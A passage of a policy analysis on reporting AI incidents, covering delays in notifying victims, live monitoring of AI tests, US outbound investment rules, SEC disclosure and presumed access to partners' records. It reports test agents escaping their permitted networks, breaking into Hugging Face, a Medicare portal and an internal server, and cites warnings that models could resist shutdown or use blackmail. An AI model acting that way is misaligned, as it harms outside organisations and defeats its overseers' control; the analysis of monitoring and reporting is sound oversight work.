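If each developer had found the incident within a week but taken as long as it actually did to notify the victim, the total delay would have fallen from 83 days to 36 in Australia, from 81 to 16 in Philadelphia, and from at least 88 to 10 in the earliest contractor case. This assumes that a weekly review would have identified the incidents, which is plausible because later reviews of the same kinds of records did.

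This problem calls for a duty to monitor tests and review the records promptly. Anthropic's first review found six relevant runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. People could not realistically have read all the runs. An automatic filter that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless runs would have produced about 1,410 false alarms, which one person could check in about six working weeks at ten minutes each. The same filter would produce about 4.8 million false alarms across 481 million transcripts, so it would need to be far more accurate, or the developer would need to limit the search to the riskiest tests.

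Live monitoring could also stop an incident before it reaches a victim. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new system that watches for models that try to escape a test or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action, ends the test and alerts a person. According to @IT, Anthropic also asks outside evaluators to check that an environment is secure before a test, and then to monitor the model's actions and network traffic live. These requests matter most when the evaluator controls the network, because a developer that sees only the model's transcript may not be able to tell a real server from a simulated one.

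### When the company with the records did not recognise the event

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's alerts worked on 27 June and 5 July, and staff investigated both times. But the people who understood the agents' behaviour and the people who could stop the tests did not reach a shared view of the danger. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act as well as to notice.

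The staff had some excuse, because in a hacking test an agent that attacks a computer may be doing what the test asks. A rule that requires staff to report "dangerous" behaviour would leave them with the same difficult judgement. A rule that requires them to stop the test and tell a named manager whenever an agent gets outside its permitted network would be easier to follow. Following such a rule on 26 May might have prevented the attack in July. The rule would also stop some harmless tests, but a developer can repeat those.

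Companies also need a way to compare evidence. OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact on 17 July, but OpenAI asked only about its own data. If Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's server and sent it to OpenAI that day, the two companies might have linked the attack to OpenAI three days sooner. An authority could also have made the link if it had received both Hugging Face's complaint and a near-miss report from OpenAI about the server that OpenAI shut down on 5 July. Either step would have helped Hugging Face learn sooner who was responsible and which credentials the agents still held, although neither would have prevented the attack, which ended on 13 July.

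Comparing records would have helped the State Department less. An incomplete visa application looks ordinary, and the department had no reason to suspect an AI test. If developers published the internet addresses of their test machines, agencies could search for visits from those addresses. They would still miss agents that reach a website through another company's systems, as some did in the Hugging Face attack.

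### When a company knew and did not pass it on

The clearest example of delay is the 29 days between OpenAI's internal record of the Medicare intrusion and its email to Services Australia. Some investigation before reporting was reasonable, since OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs and a mistaken report would have wasted the agency's time. But Services Australia confirmed the weakness within four days of reading the email, using its own systems and staff. OpenAI could have sent a short preliminary warning and continued investigating. Someone else could have exploited the same weakness until Services Australia took the portal offline on 15 September.

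This kind of delay calls for a reporting deadline that allows the first notice to be incomplete. Notice to the victim also needs a deadline separate from any public announcement. The security chief of Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing about the breach without mutual agreement, while his staff were still checking what the agent had done. Victims may need time to repair a system before outsiders hear about the weakness, but they can't start until the developer tells them about it.

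OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models on 16 September, six days after its email to Services Australia. Tom's Hardware reports that incidents affecting other organisations go on a "Slow Track", with an initial public notice "as soon as possible". Delaying publication makes sense if the weakness is still unfixed. However, private notice to the affected organisation is most urgent in these cases, because that organisation may still be at risk.

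A deadline for sending reports is not enough if the recipient is slow to read them and pass them on. After OpenAI's email arrived, Services Australia took five days to tell the Signals Directorate, and another four days passed before the prime minister's office heard. Services Australia had initially rated the incident as low-impact, which partly explains the delay. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for the agency, acknowledged that it could manage its inbox better and said that it also received hoaxes. Governments could give developers a contact point that is monitored at all hours, and instruct its staff to forward any credible report of an AI intrusion to the national cybersecurity agency the same day.

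## What investors must find out and what they must disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic were private when they disclosed the incidents of 2026, so the US rules on reporting cyberattacks to public shareholders did not apply to them. Anthropic has since listed its shares and must now follow those rules. Some investors must investigate an AI developer before they buy into it, and a listed company that owns part of a developer may have to tell its own shareholders about the stake.

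### Investigating a developer before buying

The US outbound investment rule, 31 CFR Part 850, restricts US investment in Chinese companies that develop certain chips, quantum technology or AI. It took effect on 2 January 2025 and covers mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau. According to Mondaq's *Treasury Department Finalizes Rule To Prohibit And Regulate U.S. Outbound Investments*, it also covers companies elsewhere that are at least 50% Chinese-owned. A US investor may not use a joint venture in another country to get around the rule if it knows that its partner does, or plans to do, covered work.

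The rule prohibits some investments and requires the investor to notify the Treasury Department of others, normally within 30 days of completing them. Whether an AI investment is prohibited or must be reported depends on what the Chinese company's systems are for and how much compute it used to train them.

| AI system that the company develops | Result for the US investor |
|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or more than 10²⁴ if the data are mainly biological sequences | Prohibited |
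| Designed only for military, government intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or intended for it | Prohibited |
| Trained with more than 10²³ operations | Must notify Treasury |
| Designed so that it can serve those military or surveillance uses, or intended for cybersecurity, digital forensics, penetration testing or the control of robots | Must notify Treasury |
| Any other | No duty |

DeepSeek-V3 was trained with roughly 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would put it in the notification range on compute alone. The rule exempts publicly traded shares and some passive investments in funds, including those of up to $2 million.

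Treasury does not publish a list of covered companies, so investors must classify each deal themselves, as National Law Review's *An Outbound Hole in Your Compliance Manual Can Be Costly* points out. They must make a "reasonable and diligent inquiry", which Treasury judges on all the facts, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Finalizes Outbound Investment Regime*. Under the rule, Treasury considers the questions an investor asked, the contractual promises it sought, and its use of public and private information. It also considers warning signs, such as evasive answers or a refusal to provide information. If an investor did not inquire properly, Treasury may treat it as having had reason to know what a proper inquiry would have revealed.

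### When the developer refuses to answer

Suppose investor I, a US company, wants to put $50 million into E, an unlisted Chinese developer. E has published the size of its only large model, 70 billion weights, but refuses to disclose how much compute or how many tokens it used to train the model.

Investor I can still narrow the range. By the usual formula, each training token takes 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ = 4.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the run would pass the notification threshold of 10²³ FLOP after about 240 billion tokens and the ban threshold of 10²⁵ after about 24 trillion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens. E's model has therefore almost certainly passed the notification threshold, but it may or may not have passed the threshold for a ban.

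A second estimate comes from E's accounts, which show that E rented 4,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and averaged 40% of it, the chips performed about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to trigger a ban. If a third of that went to other work, the run used only about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Investor I could then ask E only to promise in the contract that it has trained no model with more than 10²⁵ operations and is not planning to, which would reveal little about E's methods. If E refuses even that, the refusal and the chip bill both suggest a problem, and it would be unwise to invest. Notifying Treasury as a precaution would not make a prohibited investment lawful. The maximum civil penalty is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to Mondaq's *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under The Outbound Investment Security Program*. For investor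 I that would be $100 million, and Treasury could also make it sell the stake.

If E makes the promise and it turns out to be false, investor I is in a much better position because it can show what it asked, what E answered and how it checked the answer. It would have to notify Treasury within 30 days of learning the truth.

Treasury has begun to enforce the rule. On 7 October 2026 it announced a $200,000 penalty against Amidi, a US company whose Chinese fund had invested $92,478 in a Chinese robotics and AI developer, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Announces First Civil Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program*. The investment was apparently legal, but Amidi had not notified Treasury, which found the deal through its own monitoring. A US parent can be liable for a foreign subsidiary's investment that it did not know about, so it needs a way to learn of such deals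 in time.

### The proposal to drop the compute thresholds

The Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act) of December 2025 wrote the programme into statute. It added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro to the countries covered, and required Treasury to issue new rules by 13 March 2027. Treasury published its proposal on 26 October 2026 and is taking comments until 7 December. The existing rule applies until the new one takes effect (A&O Shearman, *Treasury Proposes Significant Expansion Of U.S. Outbound Investment Security Program*, 2026).

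The proposal would abolish the compute thresholds and prohibit covered investments in any covered foreign company that develops an AI system of any size or for any purpose. According to Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026), Treasury's reasons are that no single measure is good enough to identify advanced models and that end uses have become harder to tell apart.

Investor I would no longer need to know E's training compute, because E clearly develops AI. The difficult cases would be companies that build on other companies' models. A Chinese firm that adds an agent to someone else's model and sells the product would count as a developer, but one that adapts such a model strictly for internal, non-commercial use would not. A holding company could also count, even if it only gives an affiliate's AI work "high-level oversight". Investors would therefore need to know less about training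 and more about products and corporate structure, which are usually easier to check.

Treasury would also offer investors non-binding feedback on specific deals and has raised the idea of a public database of covered companies, according to National Law Review's *Treasury Proposes Expansion of the Outbound Investment Program*. A database would remove much of the guesswork about which companies are covered. A complete ban would end the notices Treasury now gets about permitted AI investments. Treasury has received about 100 notices since January 2025, covering semiconductors as well as AI.

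### Reporting a stake to shareholders

How a listed company reports a stake in a developer or a data-centre venture depends on how much influence it has over that business. If it controls the business, it combines the business's assets, debts, revenue and costs with its own. If it has only significant influence, which accountants generally presume when it holds at least 20% of the votes, it uses the equity method and records its share of the business's profit or loss. It generally records a smaller stake at the market price. If the shares have no market price, it can record them at cost and adjust that value when a new sale provides a price.

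Outsiders normally don't see the other company's full accounts under any of these methods. However, Rule 3-09 of the SEC's Regulation S-X requires an investor using the equity method to file the other company's separate financial statements if the stake exceeds 20% of the investor's total assets, or if the investor's share of that company's pre-tax profit or loss exceeds 20% of its own pre-tax result. The second test can also involve comparing revenues when both companies have an established business.

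In the invented case, investor I owns 50% of the data-centre venture J, which is new and has no revenue. Suppose the investor is listed and has $60 billion in assets and $4 billion in pre-tax profit. Its stake in J is worth $9 billion, or 15% of its assets, so the stake does not meet the first test. But its share of J's loss is $900 million, or 22.5% of its own profit, so the investor must file J's statements. It therefore needs a term in the joint-venture agreement requiring J to produce audited accounts on time.

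J's financial statements would show what the building cost, how much J owes and probably how much rent it expects, but not what D trained there. Assuming that investor I's 15% non-voting stake in D gives investor I no significant influence, Rule 3-09 would not apply to the stake, even if it were worth more than all of investor I's other assets.

The table shows how Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet described their stakes in results for 2025.

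| Investor | How it accounted for the stake | What it told shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, in OpenAI | Equity method | OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter to September, and OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's contracted future commercial revenue at the end of December |
| Amazon, in Anthropic | Convertible notes at fair value; non-voting preferred shares at cost, adjusted for new sales | A pre-tax gain of $9.5 billion in the quarter to September |
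| Alphabet, in Anthropic | Among its shares in private companies | A gain of $8 billion on one private company in the quarter to March, which Alphabet did not name and press reports identified as Anthropic |

Microsoft's net income in the September quarter was $27.7 billion, so OpenAI's losses reduced it by about a tenth. If that share was typical of a full year, Microsoft was well below the 20% level at which it would have to file OpenAI's accounts.

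Anthropic's listing makes its value easier to follow. Amazon and Google each held more than $100 billion of Anthropic at the offer price of $83 a share, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). If both companies now value their stakes at the market price, a 10% fall in Anthropic's share price would cut each company's pre-tax profit by more than $10 billion. An incident at Anthropic could therefore matter to Amazon's shareholders even if it didn't affect Amazon's own systems.

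### Revenue from companies the provider part-owns

Gains and losses on an investor's stake in a developer do not show how much business the two do with each other. Connor, Huffman and Zhou (2026), in *Risk Disclosure Lessons For AI Cos. From Dot-Com Era*, warn that public companies often disclose little about how much they depend on a customer they partly own, or on that customer's ability to keep raising money. They compare this with Global Crossing, a telecoms company that went bankrupt in 2002. The SEC alleged that it had not adequately disclosed its growing reliance on deals to swap network capacity with other carriers. Its accounts could mislead investors about demand even if they followed the formal rules.

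*What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* (Lee, 2026) proposes that cloud providers publish the percentage of their cloud revenue that comes from companies in which they hold shares, debt or convertible notes. Lee worries that a provider can invest in a developer partly through cloud credits, count the developer's use of those credits as revenue, and then cite the growth to justify more investment. Lee argues that the SEC could require the figure by changing its own rules, without a new law.

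Existing rules can miss such customers at a very large company. US accounting standards require a company to disclose when a single customer provides at least 10% of its total revenue. Amazon had revenue of roughly $700 billion in 2025, so a customer would have had to pay it about $70 billion that year to reach that threshold. Anthropic's commitment of at least $110 billion over ten years averages $11 billion a year, or about 1.6% of Amazon's 2025 revenue. That $11 billion would be a much larger share of Amazon's cloud revenue, and Lee wants that share disclosed.

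Providers could object that the percentage would expose a customer's spending. Suppose C1 had $40 billion in cloud revenue and reported that 15% came from part-owned companies. If D were the only such company, anyone could calculate that D had paid C1 $6 billion. The objection is weak for a listed developer, whose own accounts already show its total computing costs. It is stronger for a private one, though a yearly total would reveal little about its next training run. The percentage would help shareholders judge how much the provider depends on the developer, but it would not help them judge safety.

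### Cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K

Since December 2023, US-listed companies have had to report material cybersecurity incidents on Form 8-K, which they use to announce important events between regular reports. An incident is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A company must decide whether an incident is material without unreasonable delay after discovering it, and must file the report within four business days of deciding that it is. The report must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact. The US attorney general can delay publication if disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

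The rule covers systems that the company uses as well as those it owns, so an incident at a cloud provider can fall under it. The SEC declined to exempt suppliers' systems when it adopted the rule. It did say that companies generally need not ask suppliers for information outside their usual channels, but a flow-down clause creates such a channel.

Suppose D is a listed company, and C1 finds evidence on 1 March 2027 that someone has copied D's weights. C1 tells D on 11 March. D investigates and decides on Wednesday, 17 March that the theft is material. Its Form 8-K is due on Tuesday, 23 March, six days after D's decision and 22 days after C1 found the evidence. C1 may not have to file, because a theft that is disastrous for D may be immaterial to a much larger cloud company.

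If nobody has been hurt, the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois would not require D to report the theft. Investors and other readers of the filing would learn of it only because the weights are among D's most valuable assets.

The 8-K rule is much less useful when a model attacks someone else, because it covers only cybersecurity incidents that endanger the reporting company's own systems or the information on them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's internal servers. A similar event could qualify at a listed company, since the SEC's definition can include accidents. If OpenAI had been listed, the break-in at Hugging Face probably would not have qualified as OpenAI's incident unless it also endangered OpenAI's systems, but OpenAI might still have had to discuss the consequences in its next quarterly report.

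Listing also affects what a developer can tell its partners. Under the SEC's Regulation FD, a listed company that gives material information to shareholders who are likely to trade on it must generally tell the public too, unless those shareholders have agreed to keep the information confidential. If Anthropic wants to warn Amazon privately about a serious theft, it should make sure their confidentiality agreement covers the warning.

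### A separate item for AI incidents

*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding an AI-incident item to Form 8-K, modelled on the cybersecurity item. Examples of incidents include systematic model failures, major outages, errors that a company must put right for many customers, and the loss of an essential model supplied by another company. The SEC would also issue guidance on which AI risks are material, require a section on AI in annual reports, and take action against false claims.

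One piece of evidence that investors learn too little is a review of more than 7,800 Form 8-K filings about AI, which found that around two-thirds were overwhelmingly positive and avoided negative news. This shows that investors cannot rely on these filings for a balanced picture, but it is weaker evidence that companies are hiding incidents. Companies use the same form to announce new contracts, products and results, so many of the filings would be positive even if every company were candid. A stronger test would start with known AI incidents and check how many of the listed companies involved had reported them.

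The October 2025 paper also points to a "near exponential rise" in shareholder lawsuits over false or misleading statements about AI. It reports seven cases in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the part of 2025 before it was published. The number doubled once and then roughly levelled off, so the lawsuits show that investors are dissatisfied but not that cases are growing exponentially.

The cybersecurity item is a more persuasive precedent. Strauss and his co-authors report that companies now disclose cyber incidents faster and in a more comparable form. They attribute this partly to guidance the SEC had issued since 2011, which gave companies time to prepare. An AI item would have no such earlier guidance, and companies might at first disagree widely about what to report.

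### What Anthropic's prospectus tells investors

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, selling about 980 million shares for $81.3 billion. Trading opened at $111.50 a share. Its registration statement, the S-1, is the fullest account of its risks that it has been required to give investors. Risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.

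According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned that models could "resist shutdown", attempt blackmail to stay in operation, or gain access to other organisations' systems. It also warned that a model used to build later ones could pass on flaws that are hard to detect. An accident at another company could also hurt Anthropic by causing a public backlash or new regulation.

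The filing also mentions real incidents. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes one in September 2025, when Anthropic detected what it called a Chinese state-sponsored group using its Claude Code tool to try to break into about 30 targets, with a few successes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic also cited its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous models can do.

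Anthropic had a legal reason to include real cases. In 2021 a US appeals court covering California allowed shareholders to sue Alphabet over reports that described a security failure as only a possibility, when Alphabet had already discovered one in its social network, Google+. A company runs a similar risk if it warns only that its models "could" enter other systems when it knows that they have.

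Anthropic disclosed that it relies on the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC as well as on its cloud and chip partners. It had committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to cover the first year's payments, but it will need far more revenue or funding for the rest. It also warned that its checks on customers' identities vary by sales channel.

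Investors get less help judging how likely a serious incident is. Anthropic publishes that kind of assessment separately. In its August 2026 risk report, the company raised its rating for one risk, that a model with access to an organisation's systems would tamper with them, from "very low" to "low". SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic attributed the change to the recent incidents. The press accounts of the prospectus describe no equivalent rating, and none mentions the training compute of a particular model or a full list of incidents with dates. US securities rules require a company to explain what makes its shares risky, but do not specifically require any of these disclosures.

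Mowshowitz criticises the filing's tone, arguing that Anthropic mentions the danger to humanity only briefly, treats most problems with model behaviour as ordinary business risks, and tries to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The filing's length is a poor answer to this criticism, since a long list of risks can make it hard to tell which ones management worries about most.

In its first annual report as a listed company, due in early 2027, Anthropic will have to add a description of how it manages cybersecurity risks, including whether it has a process for overseeing risks from its suppliers.

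OpenAI's investors have less public information. The company submitted a confidential draft registration to the SEC in June 2026, a week after Anthropic disclosed its own plans, but had not decided when to list, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). A confidential filing lets a company prepare without publishing its accounts or risk factors, as The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* explains. OpenAI would have to publish the registration at least 15 days before it formally presents the shares to investors. Until then, its private investors depend on their contracts and on fraud law, which also applies to private share sales.

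### Whether materiality protects the public

Materiality is a test of what matters to investors, and harm to other people may cost a company very little. If an Anthropic agent disabled a hospital's appointment system for a day and Anthropic paid $10 million in compensation, the payment would be less than 0.1% of its third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. Patients and regulators would want to know about the incident, but Anthropic could argue that a reasonable investor would not care. The same payment might be material for a small developer, so the test could require a report from that developer but not from Anthropic, even though Anthropic's model is more widely used.

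Defenders of securities disclosure can reply that materiality depends on more than a percentage of revenue. US courts also consider how likely a future event is and how large its effects would be, and SEC staff have said that context can make a small sum material. If the hospital incident showed that the agent could escape control elsewhere, Anthropic would have to consider that customers might leave or a government might halt sales. Strauss et al. add that courts and companies already understand effects on operations, customers and financial results better than abstract measures of a model's capability. Public reports also give insurers, auditors and lenders information they can use to charge risky companies more.

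This reply works for dangers that are likely to cost the company money, but it fails when victims cannot trace the harm to the developer, or when the damage would be too widespread for the company ever to pay for. The company is also the first to judge what is material, and disclosure might lower its share price. Strauss and his co-authors accept that corporate disclosure cannot fully deal with opaque models whose behaviour changes quickly and whose effects are hard to trace.

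Lawmakers could therefore make the same facts trigger two separate duties. If D's agent enters a hospital's network, D would tell the hospital and the safety authority regardless of the effect on its share price. It would then decide whether the incident is also material to investors.

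## When the law can presume access to a partner's information

A company can report an incident to investors or an authority only if it knows about it, and the evidence may be in a partner's records. Suppose thieves copy developer D's weights from cloud provider C1's machines. C1's network records show the transfer, but D does not report the theft.

The law could impute C1's knowledge to D, so that D counts as knowing of the theft as soon as C1 does. It could presume that D was able to get the records, so that D cannot excuse itself by saying it never looked at them. Or it could require D to ask for them.

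| Rule | What the authority has to prove | What clears D |
|---|---|---|
| Imputed knowledge | C1 knew of the theft | Proof that C1 did not know |
| Presumed ability | C1 had the records, and the law applies the presumption to companies in D's position | Proof that D could not have got them |
| Duty to ask | D did not make a proper request | Proof of a proper request, even if C1 refused it |

Suppose D asks for the records the day after the transfer, and C1 refuses because their contract gives D no right to see them. Under imputed knowledge, D breaks the law by not reporting a theft it could not have discovered. Under presumed ability, the refusal is good evidence that D could not get the records. Under a duty to ask, D has already complied by asking.

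US law already treats a company as knowing what its agents know, if the knowledge matters to their work for the company. This rule appears in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of case law that courts often follow. It has exceptions for an agent who acts against the company's interests and for one who owes somebody else a duty of secrecy. D's employees are its agents, but an independent supplier such as C1 usually is not, so a presumption about C1's records would need a separate law.

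### What AI law presumes so far

The frontier-model laws of California, New York, Illinois and the EU contain no general presumption that a company has its partner's information, and the two Commerce Department proposals of 2024 contained none either. A less prominent bill may contain one, but the main rules have only two substitutes. US outbound investment law can treat an investor that did not inquire adequately as having had reason to know the answer, and EU guidelines use a low compute figure in place of one that a company does not know.

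The closest wording to a presumption of access is in an appendix to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). A developer that has signed the code can do less work on a new model if it shows that the model is at least as safe as a "safe reference model". For example, it need not update its report to the AI Office every six months or publish a summary. The developer can use a model as the reference only if it has "sufficient visibility" into that model's design, capabilities and safeguards.

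The code assumes that a developer has this visibility into a model if it built the model itself or has all the information needed for a full risk assessment, including the weights. If C1 wanted to compare its new model with D's, neither storing an encrypted copy of D's weights nor owning half of D would be enough.

This assumption follows from access C1 already has, so it offers little guidance on when a law could infer access from a partnership. It also reduces C1's duties, so C1 has a reason to prove that it has the information, whereas it would have a reason to deny this if the law used a presumption to punish a missed report.

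The code attaches consequences to missing information without presuming that the developer has it, an approach lawmakers could copy. A developer that knows too little about the reference model must allow a wider safety margin when comparing its own model with it. An incident report need only be accurate to the best of the developer's knowledge, but it must record which of the required facts are missing.

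### Shares and votes

Under ASC 323, the US accounting standard for the equity method, an investor with at least 20% of a company's votes is presumed to have significant influence over it, and an investor with less is presumed not to. Evidence can rebut either presumption.

Evidence against significant influence includes a failed attempt by the investor to get a seat on the board, or a small group of majority owners who run the business without regard to the investor's views. It also includes a failed attempt to obtain financial information that the investor needs and other shareholders don't get. The investor must have asked for the information to rely on this last kind of evidence. A reporting law could likewise accept a documented refusal as evidence that a company lacked access to its partner's information.

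The 20% threshold would work badly for AI incidents. In the invented case, if votes follow shares, the rule would presume that all three owners of the data-centre venture J have significant influence over it. It would not distinguish C1, which works in the building every day, from investor I, which receives accounts. It would also presume that Amazon has no such influence over Anthropic, because Amazon's shares carry no votes. Yet the FTC found that cloud partners could obtain detailed technical and financial information through their contracts.

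Accountants can tolerate such errors because the presumption mainly affects how an investor records its stake. A reporting law that used the same threshold to impose fines would need better evidence of access.

### Reasonable effort, legal rights and practical ability

US chemical law is a closer analogy because it governs reports to a safety regulator. Under the Environmental Protection Agency's Chemical Data Reporting rule, manufacturers and importers must report information that is "known to or reasonably ascertainable by" them. This means all the information they possess or control, plus whatever a reasonable person in a similar position would be expected to possess, control or know. According to the agency's guidance on this standard, a company may have to ask outside its own organisation to fill gaps.

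The comparison with a similar company prevents a manufacturer from escaping the duty by keeping unusually poor records. It also protects a small company from having to match the largest one. For D, the comparison would depend on what network records a developer of its size normally gets from a cloud provider, which is not yet settled because most of these contracts are secret.

The chemical rule also covers trade secrets. If an importer does not know what is in a product because the supplier keeps the formula confidential, the importer asks the supplier to send the chemical's identity directly to the agency. The two companies then make a joint submission. Similarly, D could report a suspected theft and ask C1 to send its traffic records to the authority.

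In US civil lawsuits, one side can demand documents in the other's "possession, custody, or control" under Rule 34 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Courts disagree about what counts as control when a third company has the documents. Some require a legal right to obtain them, while others accept the practical ability to do so.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states, applied the legal-right test in *In re Citric Acid Litigation* (1999). A company suing over price-fixing wanted the US accounting firm Coopers & Lybrand to produce documents held by the Swiss firm of the same name. Both firms belonged to one international network, but the court did not order production because the Swiss firm could lawfully refuse the American firm's request. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, used the practical-ability test in *Shcherbakovskiy v. Da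 Capo Al Fine* (2007), though it added that nobody has to produce documents they cannot obtain.

Suppose D has no contractual right to C1's network records, but a C1 engineer has always sent them when asked. A test of practical ability describes this relationship more accurately than a test of legal right. But D cannot predict whether the engineer will still help once lawyers are involved, and C1 might stop sending the records if doing so had legal consequences. A legal right is therefore the safer basis for a penalty, though past cooperation is reason enough to require D to ask.

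Some courts that use the legal-right test also expect a party to say who else has relevant documents. Doing so would take D almost no effort, and an authority that knows of C1's records can request them directly from C1.

Securities law shows what a company might say when it cannot get the facts. Rule 12b-21 lets a listed company leave required information out of a filing if the information is unknown and not reasonably available, either because getting it would take unreasonable effort or expense or because only an unaffiliated person knows it. The company must still give the information it has, with its sources. It must also either show why the effort or expense would be unreasonable, or state that it is not affiliated with the person who has the information and give the result of its request to that person.

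If D were listed and C1 refused to explain a suspicious transfer, D could therefore file what it knew and disclose the refusal. If a subsidiary held the facts, D could not use the excuse that only an outsider knew them. The rule presumes more access within a corporate group than between independent companies, which is sensible because a parent can usually order a subsidiary to answer.

### How EU regulators abandoned imputed knowledge

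European data-protection regulators once proposed treating a customer as aware of a data breach as soon as its supplier was, but later dropped the proposal. The customer (the controller) has 72 hours to report a breach after becoming aware of it. EU law does not specify whether the customer becomes aware when the supplier (the processor) does or only when the supplier tells it.

The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Personal data breach notification under Regulation 2016/679* (2017), a draft by the EU's data-protection authorities, held that a controller should "in principle" count as aware of a breach once its processor is, because the controller uses the processor for its own purposes. The draft recommended that processors notify controllers immediately.

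Companies had been negotiating on the opposite assumption. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, controllers often asked processors for notice within 24 hours, and both sides believed the controller's legal deadline started when the notice arrived. Under the draft, those 24 hours would have counted toward the controller's 72-hour deadline.

The Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2017), a think tank funded by a law firm and 56 companies, asked the authorities to delete the sentence. It argued that the law deliberately created two steps, each with its own timing, and that the draft merged them. It also argued that a processor often lacks the context to recognise a reportable breach. For instance, it may not know whether the data concern real people or are dummy records for testing.

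The argument about context is sound, even though the think tank's members had an interest in a later deadline. The argument applies equally to C1, which cannot distinguish a theft from a backup.

The think tank also pointed out that some supply chains have four or five layers. If the draft had imputed knowledge along a whole chain, and each of four companies took 24 hours to tell the next, the controller would have heard after 96 hours, a day after its deadline.

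The Article 29 Working Party adopted revised guidelines on breach notification on 6 February 2018. Mondaq's *Article 29 Data Protection Working Party GDPR Guidelines on Breach Notification* explains that a controller now counts as aware of a breach once the processor has informed it. OneTrust, which sells compliance software, says in *Article 29 WP Guidelines GDPR Data Breach* that controllers and processors had received the draft badly, and that under it even a diligent processor would have left controllers little time to prepare a report.

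The Working Party does not appear to have published its reasons for the change. One of them may be in *Guidelines 09/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023), from the EDPB, which replaced the Working Party. The guidelines keep the later starting point and note that a processor might not know all the relevant facts, such as whether the controller still has a copy of data the processor has lost. This is close to the think tank's argument, but does not prove that the argument caused the change.

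Even with the later start, the EDPB expects a controller to have measures in place to become aware of breaches in good time, and to set out in its contract how the processor will notify it. The processor need only establish that a breach has occurred, and the controller assesses the risk.

### When a controller should have known

A case against Twitter dealt with a failure of that arrangement. Twitter International Company, in Ireland, was the controller, and its US sister company, Twitter, Inc., was the processor. An outside security company found a bug that could make protected tweets public if users changed their email address on an Android device, according to Inside Privacy's *Twitter Fine*. The security company told Twitter, Inc., which concluded that EU data law might apply and began its internal breach procedure.

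Staff then failed to add the Irish company's data protection officer to the incident ticket, so the Irish company first heard of the breach on 7 January 2019. It notified the Irish regulator the next day and argued that it had met the 72-hour deadline. Arthur Cox's *Data Protection Commission Imposes a fine on Twitter* (2020) reports that the breach affected at least 88,726 users in Europe and that Twitter had recognised it internally on 26 December.

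In its *Decision exercising corrective powers made under the Data Protection Act 2018* (2021), the Data Protection Commission accepted that the Irish company learned of the breach on 7 January, but found that it ought to have been aware by 3 January at the latest. The 72-hour deadline therefore fell on 6 January, and the report was about two days late. The regulator fined the company €450,000 for reporting late and documenting the breach poorly, according to the EDPB's *Irish Data Protection Commission announces decision in Twitter inquiry* (2020).

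Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Irish DPA Issues €450,000 Fine Against Twitter for Data Breach Following EDPB* calls this "constructive knowledge". A controller must have an effective process for hearing from its processors, and if that process fails and delays the report, the law treats the controller as if it had known. The case is weaker authority for D and C1 because the two companies belonged to one group and used a shared procedure, so the Irish company had more power to fix the process than most customers have over a cloud provider.

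The next table applies a 72-hour deadline to the earlier example, in which C1 finds evidence of a theft on day 0 and tells D on day 10. It assumes that C1 would have told D by day 2 if it had a working process.

| Approach | When D's clock starts | D's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 draft | Day 0 | Day 3 |
| Final guidelines | Day 10 | Day 13 |
| Constructive knowledge, as in the Twitter case | Day 2 | Day 5 |

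Under the draft, D would have missed its deadline a week before it heard of the theft. Under the final guidelines alone, nobody would have to report until day 13, but C1 would probably have broken its own duty to tell D without undue delay. AI law imposes no such duty on cloud providers. Lawmakers who copied the later starting point without the supplier's duty would leave C1 free not to tell D. Constructive knowledge would pressure D to arrange prompt notice, and applying it is fair if D could have done so.

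### Conditions for a fair presumption

These examples suggest five conditions, all of which a company should meet before the law presumes that it could get a partner's information.

The law can presume that a company has access to a partner's information only if the company has a right to it. A contract, a lease or a statute can provide that right, but a partnership or a block of shares is not enough. The law should also count rights that similar companies normally obtain. Otherwise, a company could avoid the presumption by signing a contract with weaker information rights than its competitors have.

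The partner must also record the information and still have it. If C1 keeps network logs for 90 days and D has its first reason to ask on day 120, the presumption should fail. Lawmakers who want the presumption to last longer would have to require C1 to keep the logs longer.

Sharing has to be lawful. Competition, privacy and secrecy rules may stop C1 from giving D certain records but allow it to give them to an authority. In that case the law should require C1 to send the records to the authority and not hold D responsible for them.

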